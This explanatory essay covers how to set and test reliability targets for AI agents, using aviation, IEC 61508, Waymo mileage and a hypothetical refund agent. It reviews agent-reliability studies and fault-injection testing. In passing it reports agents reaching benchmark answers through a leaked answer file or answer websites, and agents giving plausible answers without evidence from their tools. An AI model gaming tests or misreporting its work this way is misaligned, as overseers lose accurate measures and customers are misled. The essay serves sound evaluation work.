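Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces this limit to a rule that no such failure should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. The aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so their total flying time is roughly a billion hours.

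The limit applies separately to each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is one per billion hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, would average one accident every million hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that one condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of causing a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

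The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) also states that no single failure should have catastrophic effects, which are those that prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety equipment. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels limit the chance that it fails when needed. Level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every two years, and the operator accepts one explosion in 10,000 years. The shutdown may then fail on at most one in 5,000 demands, which falls within level 3. For equipment in frequent or continuous use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

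Internet companies usually accept far more failures. A service with a target of 99.9% has an *error budget* of 0.1%, or 1,000 failed requests in a million. Google's engineers popularised the rule that a team may keep releasing new features until it has used up its error budget, and then works on reliability instead.

| Practice | Highest acceptable rate | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 1 per billion flight hours | Each catastrophic failure condition |
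| IEC 61508, level 4, rarely used equipment | 1 in 10,000 demands | One safety function |
| IEC 61508, level 1, rarely used equipment | 1 in 10 demands | One safety function |
| Online service with a 99.9% target | 1 in 1,000 requests | All failures together |

The units make these rates hard to compare. A level 4 shutdown system that has to act every two years and fails on one demand in 10,000 would fail once in 20,000 years, or about 175 million hours. That rate is much closer to aviation's limit than it looks in the table.

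An error budget suits failures that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as a page that loads on the second try. Even a very strict budget can obscure important differences between patterns of failure. Littlewood and Strigini mention an air traffic control system that was allowed only three seconds of downtime a year, and point out that a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones with the same total duration.

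### Dividing a target among the components

If the refund agent is a series system and the shop wants it to succeed on 99.9% of requests, the product law gives the reliability that each component needs. For eight equally reliable components with independent failures,

r = 0.999^(1/8) = 0.999875

Each component must therefore work on 99.9875% of requests, which allows 1.25 failures in 10,000. The components in the earlier example worked 99% of the time, so their failure rates would have to fall 80-fold. With twenty components, each would have to work on 99.995% of requests.

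Dividing the allowed failures among the components is simpler. A 99.9% target allows ten failed requests in 10,000, so the shop can give each component a share of those ten. If the shares add up to ten or less and each component stays within its share, the agent meets its target even if the components' failures are linked, because there can't be more failed requests than component failures.

Dividing the allowed failures equally among components is rarely sensible. The shop can't improve its bank's payment service, so if the bank promises 99.95%, that service uses five of the ten allowed failures and leaves five for the other seven components. If the payment service's failures are random timeouts, though, retrying once could bring them within an equal share. The shop should also set aside part of the ten for failures that don't belong to any single component.

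### Equal success rates with unequal harm

Suppose two agents each fail on 100 of 10,000 requests, so both meet a 99% target, but their failures cost the shop different amounts. All of the first agent's failures are needless refusals, which cost $40 each, for a total of $4,000. The second agent makes 95 needless refusals and sends five $2,000 refunds to strangers, for a total of $13,800.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures safety separately. It multiplies the share of tasks on which an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of the violations, each weighted at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Because this score is still an average, an agent that does severe harm on 1% of its tasks scores the same as one that does minor harm on 4%. Averages can hide rare catastrophes in this way, so the paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability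 score and sets a hard constraint that safety must not worsen. The shop could similarly combine its 99.9% target with a separate limit of one payment to a stranger in 100,000 requests.

Others would judge a system by its total harm, compared with the harm done by the people it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot might make operations safer. If regulators kept the robot out of hospitals until it met a strict limit for every severe failure mode, patients would meanwhile suffer from more human errors. The same applies to driverless taxis, since Waymo's have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A strict limit on one failure mode can also make another worse. For example, a car that brakes whenever it is unsure may hit fewer pedestrians but get hit from behind more often.

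This is a strong argument, but the result depends on which people the system is compared with. Waymo's crash comparison includes all human drivers in the same areas, even drunk and distracted ones, because it measures the effect on roads as they are now. To assess how well its software avoids collisions, Waymo also uses a stricter standard, a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger.

The public may want a much larger improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers are involved in about 3,200. Bloomfield and Rushby think driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. This prediction is about what the public will accept and doesn't refute the claim that a smaller improvement would save lives.

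Comparing averages also leaves out how failures cluster. An employee who misunderstands the refund rules gives wrong answers only to her own customers, while an AI agent with the same misunderstanding gives them to everyone. A good average from a year with few failures may therefore be a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.

Total harm is the better basis for deciding whether to use a system, while limits on severe failure modes are more useful for deciding what it may do alone. The shop can let its agent settle small refunds once the agent does less harm than the employees did, and still require an employee to approve refunds above $500.

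### How many clean trials a target takes

If an agent fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit of p with 95% confidence, the shop needs a test so long that an agent exactly at the limit would pass it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the *rule of three*, n trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A target of 99.9% therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

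| Target | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

An agent has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests is ten times better than the 99.9% target, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, it would have to be almost 60 times better than the target.

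If the shop changes the agent after a failure, the count starts again, because the test now concerns a different system. An agent can also pass by chance if the test is repeated enough times. Suppose an agent fails on average once in 1,000 requests, and a team rewrites its instructions after every failed attempt without making the agent more reliable. The team would still have about a 50% chance of getting 3,000 requests in a row without a failure within 14 attempts.

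The trials must also be independent. Running 300 requests ten times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials, because agents mostly succeed every time or fail every time at the same task. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the tests must be a random sample of real use and that the grading must be correct. If the grader notices only half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate, not 0.1%.

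Testing the components separately takes more trials than testing the whole agent. To show that one component works on 99.9875% of requests, the shop needs about 24,000 trials without a failure, and it would have to do this for all eight components. Separate tests make sense for components that can easily be run on millions of cases, but they miss failures caused by interactions between components.

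### Finding every failure mode takes longer

The rule of three also gives the number of trials needed to see a particular failure mode. If the mode occurs with probability p, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3/p trials.

Seeing every one of 100 such modes takes longer. A mode appears at least once in n trials with probability of about 1 − e^(−np), so if the modes occur independently, all 100 appear with probability

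(1 − e^(−np))^100

The chance of seeing all 100 failure modes at least once reaches 95% when np is about 7.6, where n is the number of trials and p is the probability of each mode per trial. If each mode occurs once in 10,000 requests, a 95% chance of seeing a particular one takes about 30,000 trials, and a 95% chance of seeing them all takes about 76,000. After 30,000 trials, about five of the 100 would still be unseen on average.

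Increasing the number of failure modes from 100 to 1,000 raises the number of trials needed from 7.6/p to 9.9/p, an increase of only 30%. If the modes are ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many trials. Test length therefore depends much more on how rare the modes are than on how many there are.

Showing that the total failure rate is low can take far fewer trials than finding every failure mode. Suppose a shop's agent has 100 modes that each occur once in a million requests, so it fails once in 10,000 requests overall. The shop would need 7.6 million trials to see every mode, but 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to support a 99.9% reliability target. Most tests of 3,000 trials would reveal none of the modes. If a severe mode had its own limit of one in 100,000, showing that the agent met that limit would still take 300,000 trials in which the mode never occurred.

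### Reliability that testing alone cannot show

A clean test is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Different assumptions about ignorance would change these numbers somewhat, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that the change couldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

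In the same year, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long such a test would take. If a flight system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running one copy would wait that long, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

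Finding and repairing faults doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers removed faults from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. They generously assumed that each further repair would cut the rate by the same factor. The program would then need 23 repairs, and testers would take 340,000 years to find the last fault. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

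Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, its estimated average time to failure rose 3.7-fold, but total testing time rose almost 12-fold. As with IBM's software, the frequent faults show up first. The Bishop–Bloomfield bound likewise falls only in inverse proportion to time in use.

Systems that receive few inputs and run quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test would take 1.3 years instead of a million. An agent that makes one important decision a day would qualify only if its tests were just as fast, and somebody would have to check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

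According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which applied the formula behind the rule of three to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure the death rate to within 20%.

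*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several estimates in the billions of miles, including Kalra and Paddock's, for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't use that distribution. The 8.8 billion figure does, but it assumes 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. They probably passed 275 million in early July, since Waymo had reported earlier in the year that they were driving more than 4 million miles a week. But those miles included at least one fatal crash. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell onto the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault,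 but the human death rate also includes people who die in crashes that someone else caused.

With one death, the required distance rises from 275 to 435 million miles. If this was the only death in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the best estimate is 0.37 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of Kalra and Paddock's human rate. But the 95% upper limit is 1.75, which is above the human rate. The human rate also covers all vehicles and roads in the country, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

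Injuries are frequent enough that a safety claim can be tested much sooner. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim to be at least as safe as they are. This is why Waymo can show a clear advantage in injury crashes.

Kalra and Paddock were right that companies couldn't demonstrate a low death rate by test driving before release. Waymo accumulated its miles mainly by carrying paying passengers, and changed the software many times over those miles. Treating all 271 million miles as one test assumes that no later version was more dangerous than the earlier ones.

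### Confidence from design as well as tests

Aircraft makers claim failure rates near one per billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby think aviation's safety record justifies these claims. As well as testing the system, the makers examine its design and construction, which gives them reason to think it contains few or no faults.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such reasons with test results. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. In the remaining 5% of cases, it has some unknown failure rate. If x is the chance that such a faulty system would survive n hours, it would survive 11n hours with probability x¹¹. The chance that the system now runs for another 10n hours without failing is therefore

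(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The method is called conservative because it uses the value of x that gives the worst result. Even with that value, the chance is about 96%, compared with 9% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a test without failures supports a forecast for a period ten times as long as the test.

Most of that confidence comes from the initial 95%. If the engineers are only 50% sure that the system contains no faults, the worst case drops to about 60%. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that testing can't replace strong prior reasons for confidence. For example, if a company's method has produced eight successful systems out of eight, their formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of success, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

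For AI, the initial confidence is the hardest part to justify. Nobody can be 95% sure that a language model has no faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't currently understand such models well enough to rule faults out. They would surround the model with simpler components that engineers can examine thoroughly. With a cap in the payment software, the shop could be confident that no refund would exceed the price of the order, however unreliable the model was, but not that the agent would treat customers correctly. A driverless car is harder to protect this way, because any component that guards against collisions has to recognise other vehicles, which itself requires AI.

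An *assurance case* sets out the whole argument in writing. It starts with a main claim, such as "the agent sends money to strangers less than once in 100,000 requests". Narrower claims support it, for instance that the payment software pays only into accounts that belong to the verified customer, and these are backed by evidence such as code reviews and test results. Critics can then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that the claim depends on the identity check, which a thief with a stolen password would pass. However, the people who write the case may overlook the same dangers as the system's designers. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about mathematical proofs, which apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, not to the real world.

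Waymo uses such a document, which it calls a safety case, to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release. Its crash statistics after release provide a check on that process.

In a *staged release*, a company first puts a system into limited use, then expands that use as evidence accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must eventually run for a billion hours. In the first year, with only a few copies running, it may be enough to have confidence in the next 100,000 hours. If prior confidence in the system is strong, 10,000 hours of testing can provide that. The hours without failure in the first year then support a larger deployment in the second.

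According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman rejects this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. Under the ignorant observer's formula, every stage that doubles the total hours would have only an even chance of passing without a failure, which supports his rejection. Koopman also objects that early users face a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start.

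The shop can be less strict, because it can correct most of its agent's mistakes. It could start by letting the agent issue refunds under $20, have employees review all of them, and raise the limit after every 3,000 correct ones. But the agent's performance on small refunds may not show how it would handle large ones.

### How companies deploy agents

Many companies that use AI agents limit what the agents can do so that they don't have to prove very high reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 practitioners who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, including 47% who said fewer than five.

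The product law shows why this helps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. If a person checks after every ten steps and corrects 90% of the stretches that contain a mistake, 91% of tasks end without an uncorrected mistake. Frequent checks also make sense because agents reach 99% reliability only on short tasks, and estimates of how short are very uncertain.

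Several teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* also limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do. One agent that investigates problems with a company's servers can only read data and write reports for engineers. Agents that can change software work in a closed test environment, where automatic checks examine their changes before they take effect. About half of the surveyed agents serve only their company's employees, who can more easily notice and correct mistakes.

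Formal testing is less common. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers, so they couldn't have counted 3,000 trials without a failure before release. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing versions in real use. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% said people check the agent's outputs, and 52% said they use a language model as a judge, often alongside people.

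These answers date from 2025, and agents have become far more capable since. They also come mostly from people in the researchers' professional networks, and the companies that agreed to an interview may not be typical.

A more recent survey suggests that companies still hesitate to remove people from the process. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results of VentureBeat's August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already let some agents change live systems after automatic checks alone, and another 24% were preparing to do so within a year. The combined share of 56% was down from 75% in July, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

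Such a large change within a month is probably due partly to who answered. The two surveys used separate groups of volunteers, and the August group included more people with the final say on buying AI. But the combined share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

Of the respondents whose organisations test agents or other language-model features before release, 61% said that at least one such feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure for customers within the past year. The tests may still have been useful. If each release that passes has a 5% chance of causing such a failure, a company with 20 releases a year has a 64% chance of at least one.

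Some of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* combine human review with continuous measurement. A language model rates its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts review the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. The shop could similarly have employees check 100 randomly chosen refunds a day. If all 3,000 checked in a month were correct, they would support a target of 99.9%, provided nobody had changed the agent during that month.

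## Tests designed to expose failure modes before release

Checking 100 refunds a day reveals mistakes only after they have affected customers. The shop would rather find them before release, but testing randomly chosen ordinary requests seldom reveals rare failures, because these usually occur only in rare circumstances. Suppose the payment service's confirmation gets lost on one request in 2,000, and the agent then pays a second time in 60% of those cases. A random test of 3,000 requests would have a 41% chance of showing no double payments. If the shop's engineers deliberately suppress the confirmation in 50 test requests, they should see about 30 double payments in an afternoon.

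*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives two more reasons for creating faults on purpose: some faults depend on exact timing, and others are too dangerous to wait for in live use. The shop can take many of its test cases from its FMEA table.

| Test | A failure it can reveal | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, run several times | Approves a refund on three runs and denies it on two | Applies an outdated 30-day limit every time |
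| A reworded request | Files "the kettle's going back, sort it out" as a complaint | Gets the amount wrong however the customer asks |
| A changed tool format | Reads an order date of 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March | Accepts a wrong date in the usual format |
| An injected fault | Pays twice after a lost confirmation | Mishandles a fault that nobody thought to inject |
| Harsh conditions | Skips the identity check in a very long conversation | Stops working when a password expires after six months |
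| A whole-system trial | Writes summaries so convincing that employees approve wrong refunds | Falls for a trick that thieves invent after release |

### Fifteen models and four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined repeated runs, rewordings, changed formats and injected faults in a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench is close to the refund agent's work. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer, and a program checks whether the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

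The researchers had each agent attempt every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. They scored the agents on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, with similar actions and costs |
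| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps under rewording, changed formats and tool faults |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give a score of 0.36. The formula originally gave 0 to every task with both successes and failures, until readers of the preprint pointed out the mistake.

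Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without injected faults:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, capped at 1

The scores for rewording and changed formats use the same ratio. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%.

The ratio of an agent's success rate on changed tasks to its success rate on the original tasks can be high even when failures increase greatly. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents built on two older models succeeded on 96.9% of the original tasks and 88.1% of the changed ones. The ratio is 0.91, but the failure rate almost quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%.

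For predictability, the agent rates its confidence after each task, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that rating and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is always 90% confident but succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.67. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

### Small gains over 24 months

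Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In repeated runs, agents mostly chose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

Tool faults and changed formats had little effect on most models, but rewording affected some much more than others. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for handling tool faults. Their scores for handling rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

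The dashboard also has pages for individual models. The table uses results for the 26 corrected τ-bench tasks from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
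| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Tasks with the same result every time | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Tasks that succeeded every time | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |

These scores appear to come from three attempts per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three at each of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five at each) would give that figure. With three attempts, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for outcome consistency, so an overall score of 0.829 means that 21 of the 26 tasks had the same result every time.

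Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, so repeated failure counts as much as repeated success. GPT-5.5 was consistent on only one more task than GPT-5.2, even though it got about 50% more tasks right every time. Claude 3 Haiku scored almost as well on consistency because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time. An agent that refused every request and reported 0% confidence would get full marks for both outcome consistency and predictability.

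Rabanser and colleagues count consistent failure as reliable because they want to measure reliability separately from accuracy, and because an agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to guard against. This makes sense for comparing agents of equal accuracy, but a shop that needs the right refund every time would care more about the last row, where the improvement over four months was large. Rule-breaking did not fall over the same period. Judging by the compliance scores, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of 78 attempts and GPT-5.2 in four, a difference that could easily be chance.

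According to the dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. None of the 15 models is newer than May 2026, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for later ones.

### Obvious faults and silent ones

The score of 1.00 for tool faults came from a mild test. In the published code outline, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. With an initial fault rate of 20%, the agent therefore receives a fault on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). At ten calls per task, it would encounter no faults in 81% of attempts. Nine in ten of the injected faults were also obvious, such as timeouts or server errors.

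Agents do much worse when a tool returns bad data without an error message than when it reports an error. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes tests of five agent set-ups with twelve kinds of fault. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of ten tests for the different kinds of reported error, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for bad data. The refund agent would probably notice if the policy document failed to load, but it might well accept last year's version.

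Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public collections of tool software. Under those faults, the average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. About 91% of the faults were permanent, which may have made some tasks impossible, so a low score doesn't always mean that the agent responded badly. The researchers call the mix a stress profile because people are more likely to report problems that persist. Like the Princeton score of 1.00, the 60% drop is not an estimate of everyday performance.

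They also found that agents gave plausible answers without evidence from their tools in 27 of 450 runs with faults, and nearly as often in runs without faults. A refund agent that behaved this way could tell a customer that her money was on its way without calling the payment service.

Fault injection can also test the software around the model. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recorded model replies in advance and replayed them, so that differences in the results came only from the surrounding software. When the reply to a completed action got lost or arrived late, a simple set-up repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A set-up that numbered each action and had the receiving system check the number did not repeat the action in any trial.

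Numbering the refunds would prevent double payments, but it wouldn't show the agent whether the customer had received her money. In Xu's tests, a version that numbered actions but never checked the receiving system for the outcome couldn't determine whether the action had gone through after any of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action. The version with all the safeguards handled about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest set-up, and when Xu made its record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 trials ended without a settled result.

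### Would more capable models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate tests because capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy. The formula for outcome consistency supports this. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That guarantees at least 0.96 at 99% accuracy, but only 0.36 at 80%.

The dashboard gives mixed evidence on whether more accurate agents are more reliable. Two agents with average accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8% have overall reliability scores of 0.80 and 0.73, so accuracy alone doesn't determine reliability. But the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. Iannillo and colleagues found that a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score under faults than a model from the same family with 20 billion. Both models are fairly small, so this comparison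 doesn't show whether the same is true of the strongest models.

The Princeton study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do, and with only 26 tasks, one task can shift a score noticeably. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the safety violations and wrote the rewordings, some of which may have changed the difficulty. One published example turns a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into a question about Paris, which removes a step of reasoning.

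The overall reliability score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally, which also affects the results. On τ-bench, the score rose by 0.08 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, mostly because predictability improved. A shop that never uses the agent's stated confidence could average only consistency and robustness, which would reduce the gain to 0.04.

Each benchmark also used a single scaffold, and a different scaffold could give quite different results. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a website that compares agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench benchmark after a change of scaffold and some corrections to the grading. The Princeton researchers then declared the benchmark solved.

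The study makes a good case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy, since agents with similar accuracy can behave quite differently. Its argument that reliability has stalled is weaker, because the scoring gives credit for consistent failure and hides part of the improvement.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the shop extends its refund period to 60 days but leaves 30 days in the answer key of its tests. An agent that correctly refunds a customer after 40 days would then fail the test. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the problems in the 24 excluded tasks.

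An earlier version of the dashboard allows an estimate of the effect. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives an accuracy of 51.6% on all 50 tasks, and Princeton University gives 67.7% for the same model on the 26 sound ones. With five attempts per task, those figures correspond to 121 failures in 250 attempts overall and 42 failures on the sound tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, the other 79 failures were on flawed tasks. The model would have failed only about 39 times on the flawed tasks if it had succeeded as often as it did on the sound ones. Errors in the benchmark may therefore have caused roughly 40 of the 121 failures, or a third. This estimate assumes that the flawed tasks were otherwise no harder.

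The errors also made the model look overconfident, because a model loses points for being confident in a correct answer that the key marks wrong. On the sound tasks, its predictability score rose from 0.65 to 0.78.

Faulty test software can have the same effect. The Princeton researchers found that agents in their GAIA set-up had failed every task with a certain type of spreadsheet file because the software lacked a component for reading it. Other defects made agents look better than they were. Agents had access to a file containing the right answers, and some went straight to websites that had copies of them. The researchers have since blocked both ways of getting the answers.

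Before the shop blames its agent for a failed test, an employee should read the trace and work out the right answer without looking at the answer key. The employee should also read some of the passed tests, because a lenient key or a leaked answer can let the agent pass a test it should have failed.

### Accelerated testing

Engineers use accelerated tests to make a product fail sooner than it would in ordinary use. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues describe running more tasks in the same time, supplying harder inputs, and making the environment harsher. A team could have the refund agent process a year's requests in a weekend, send it mostly confusing or deceptive requests, or make it work with a slow payment service and damaged records.

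Running more tasks gives the results that are easiest to interpret, because the failure rate per request should stay the same if the requests are typical. However, it can't speed up changes that take calendar time, such as a password expiring.

Harder inputs and harsher environments do change the failure rate, so the shop needs a model to convert its results. If the stressful conditions also occur in ordinary use, a weighted sum is enough:

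failure rate in use = sum over conditions of (share of requests × failure rate under that condition)

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests under each of three conditions and gets the shares from its logs.

| Condition | Failures in 1,000 tests | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 10,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 2 | 98.95% | 19.8 |
| Several orders in one request | 50 | 1% | 5.0 |
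| Lost payment confirmation | 600 | 0.05% | 3.0 |

The agent failed 21.7% of the tests, but its expected failure rate in use is only about 0.28%. The second figure holds only if each condition's share of requests stays the same. If an outage at the bank caused 2% of confirmations to get lost, lost confirmations alone would cause 120 failures per 10,000 requests.

Estimating ordinary failure rates from tests beyond the ordinary range requires extrapolation, which is much riskier. Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 20% of conversations with 100 messages and 11% of those with 80, while a typical conversation has ten. If the logarithm of the odds changes by the same amount with every message, the rate at ten messages would be about 1%. If the rate instead follows a power of the number of messages, it would be about 0.04%. Both formulas fit the two test results exactly, but their predictions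 differ 25-fold. Electronics makers can test chips in hot ovens because they understand how heat speeds up many kinds of wear, but nobody has a comparable law for long conversations.

Researchers can at least estimate how stress affects failure within the range they tested. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward immediately or keep waiting for a larger one. They varied the agents' assigned age, their craving for the reward and whether they could see others' choices, in 84,540 runs with eight older models. Their formula adds a baseline for each step to the effects of the conditions:

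log odds of giving in at step t = baseline for step t + effects of the conditions

The shop could fit the same formula to skipped identity checks, with conversation length and customer pressure as the conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that their controlled setting is not a proxy for full deployment.

### Trials of the whole system

In a whole-system trial, the agent works with copies of the order records and payment software, and with the real employees who will handle doubtful cases. Pan and colleagues recommend recording more than task completion. The shop should also record whether the agent stayed within its permissions, used valid information and asked for help when it should have.

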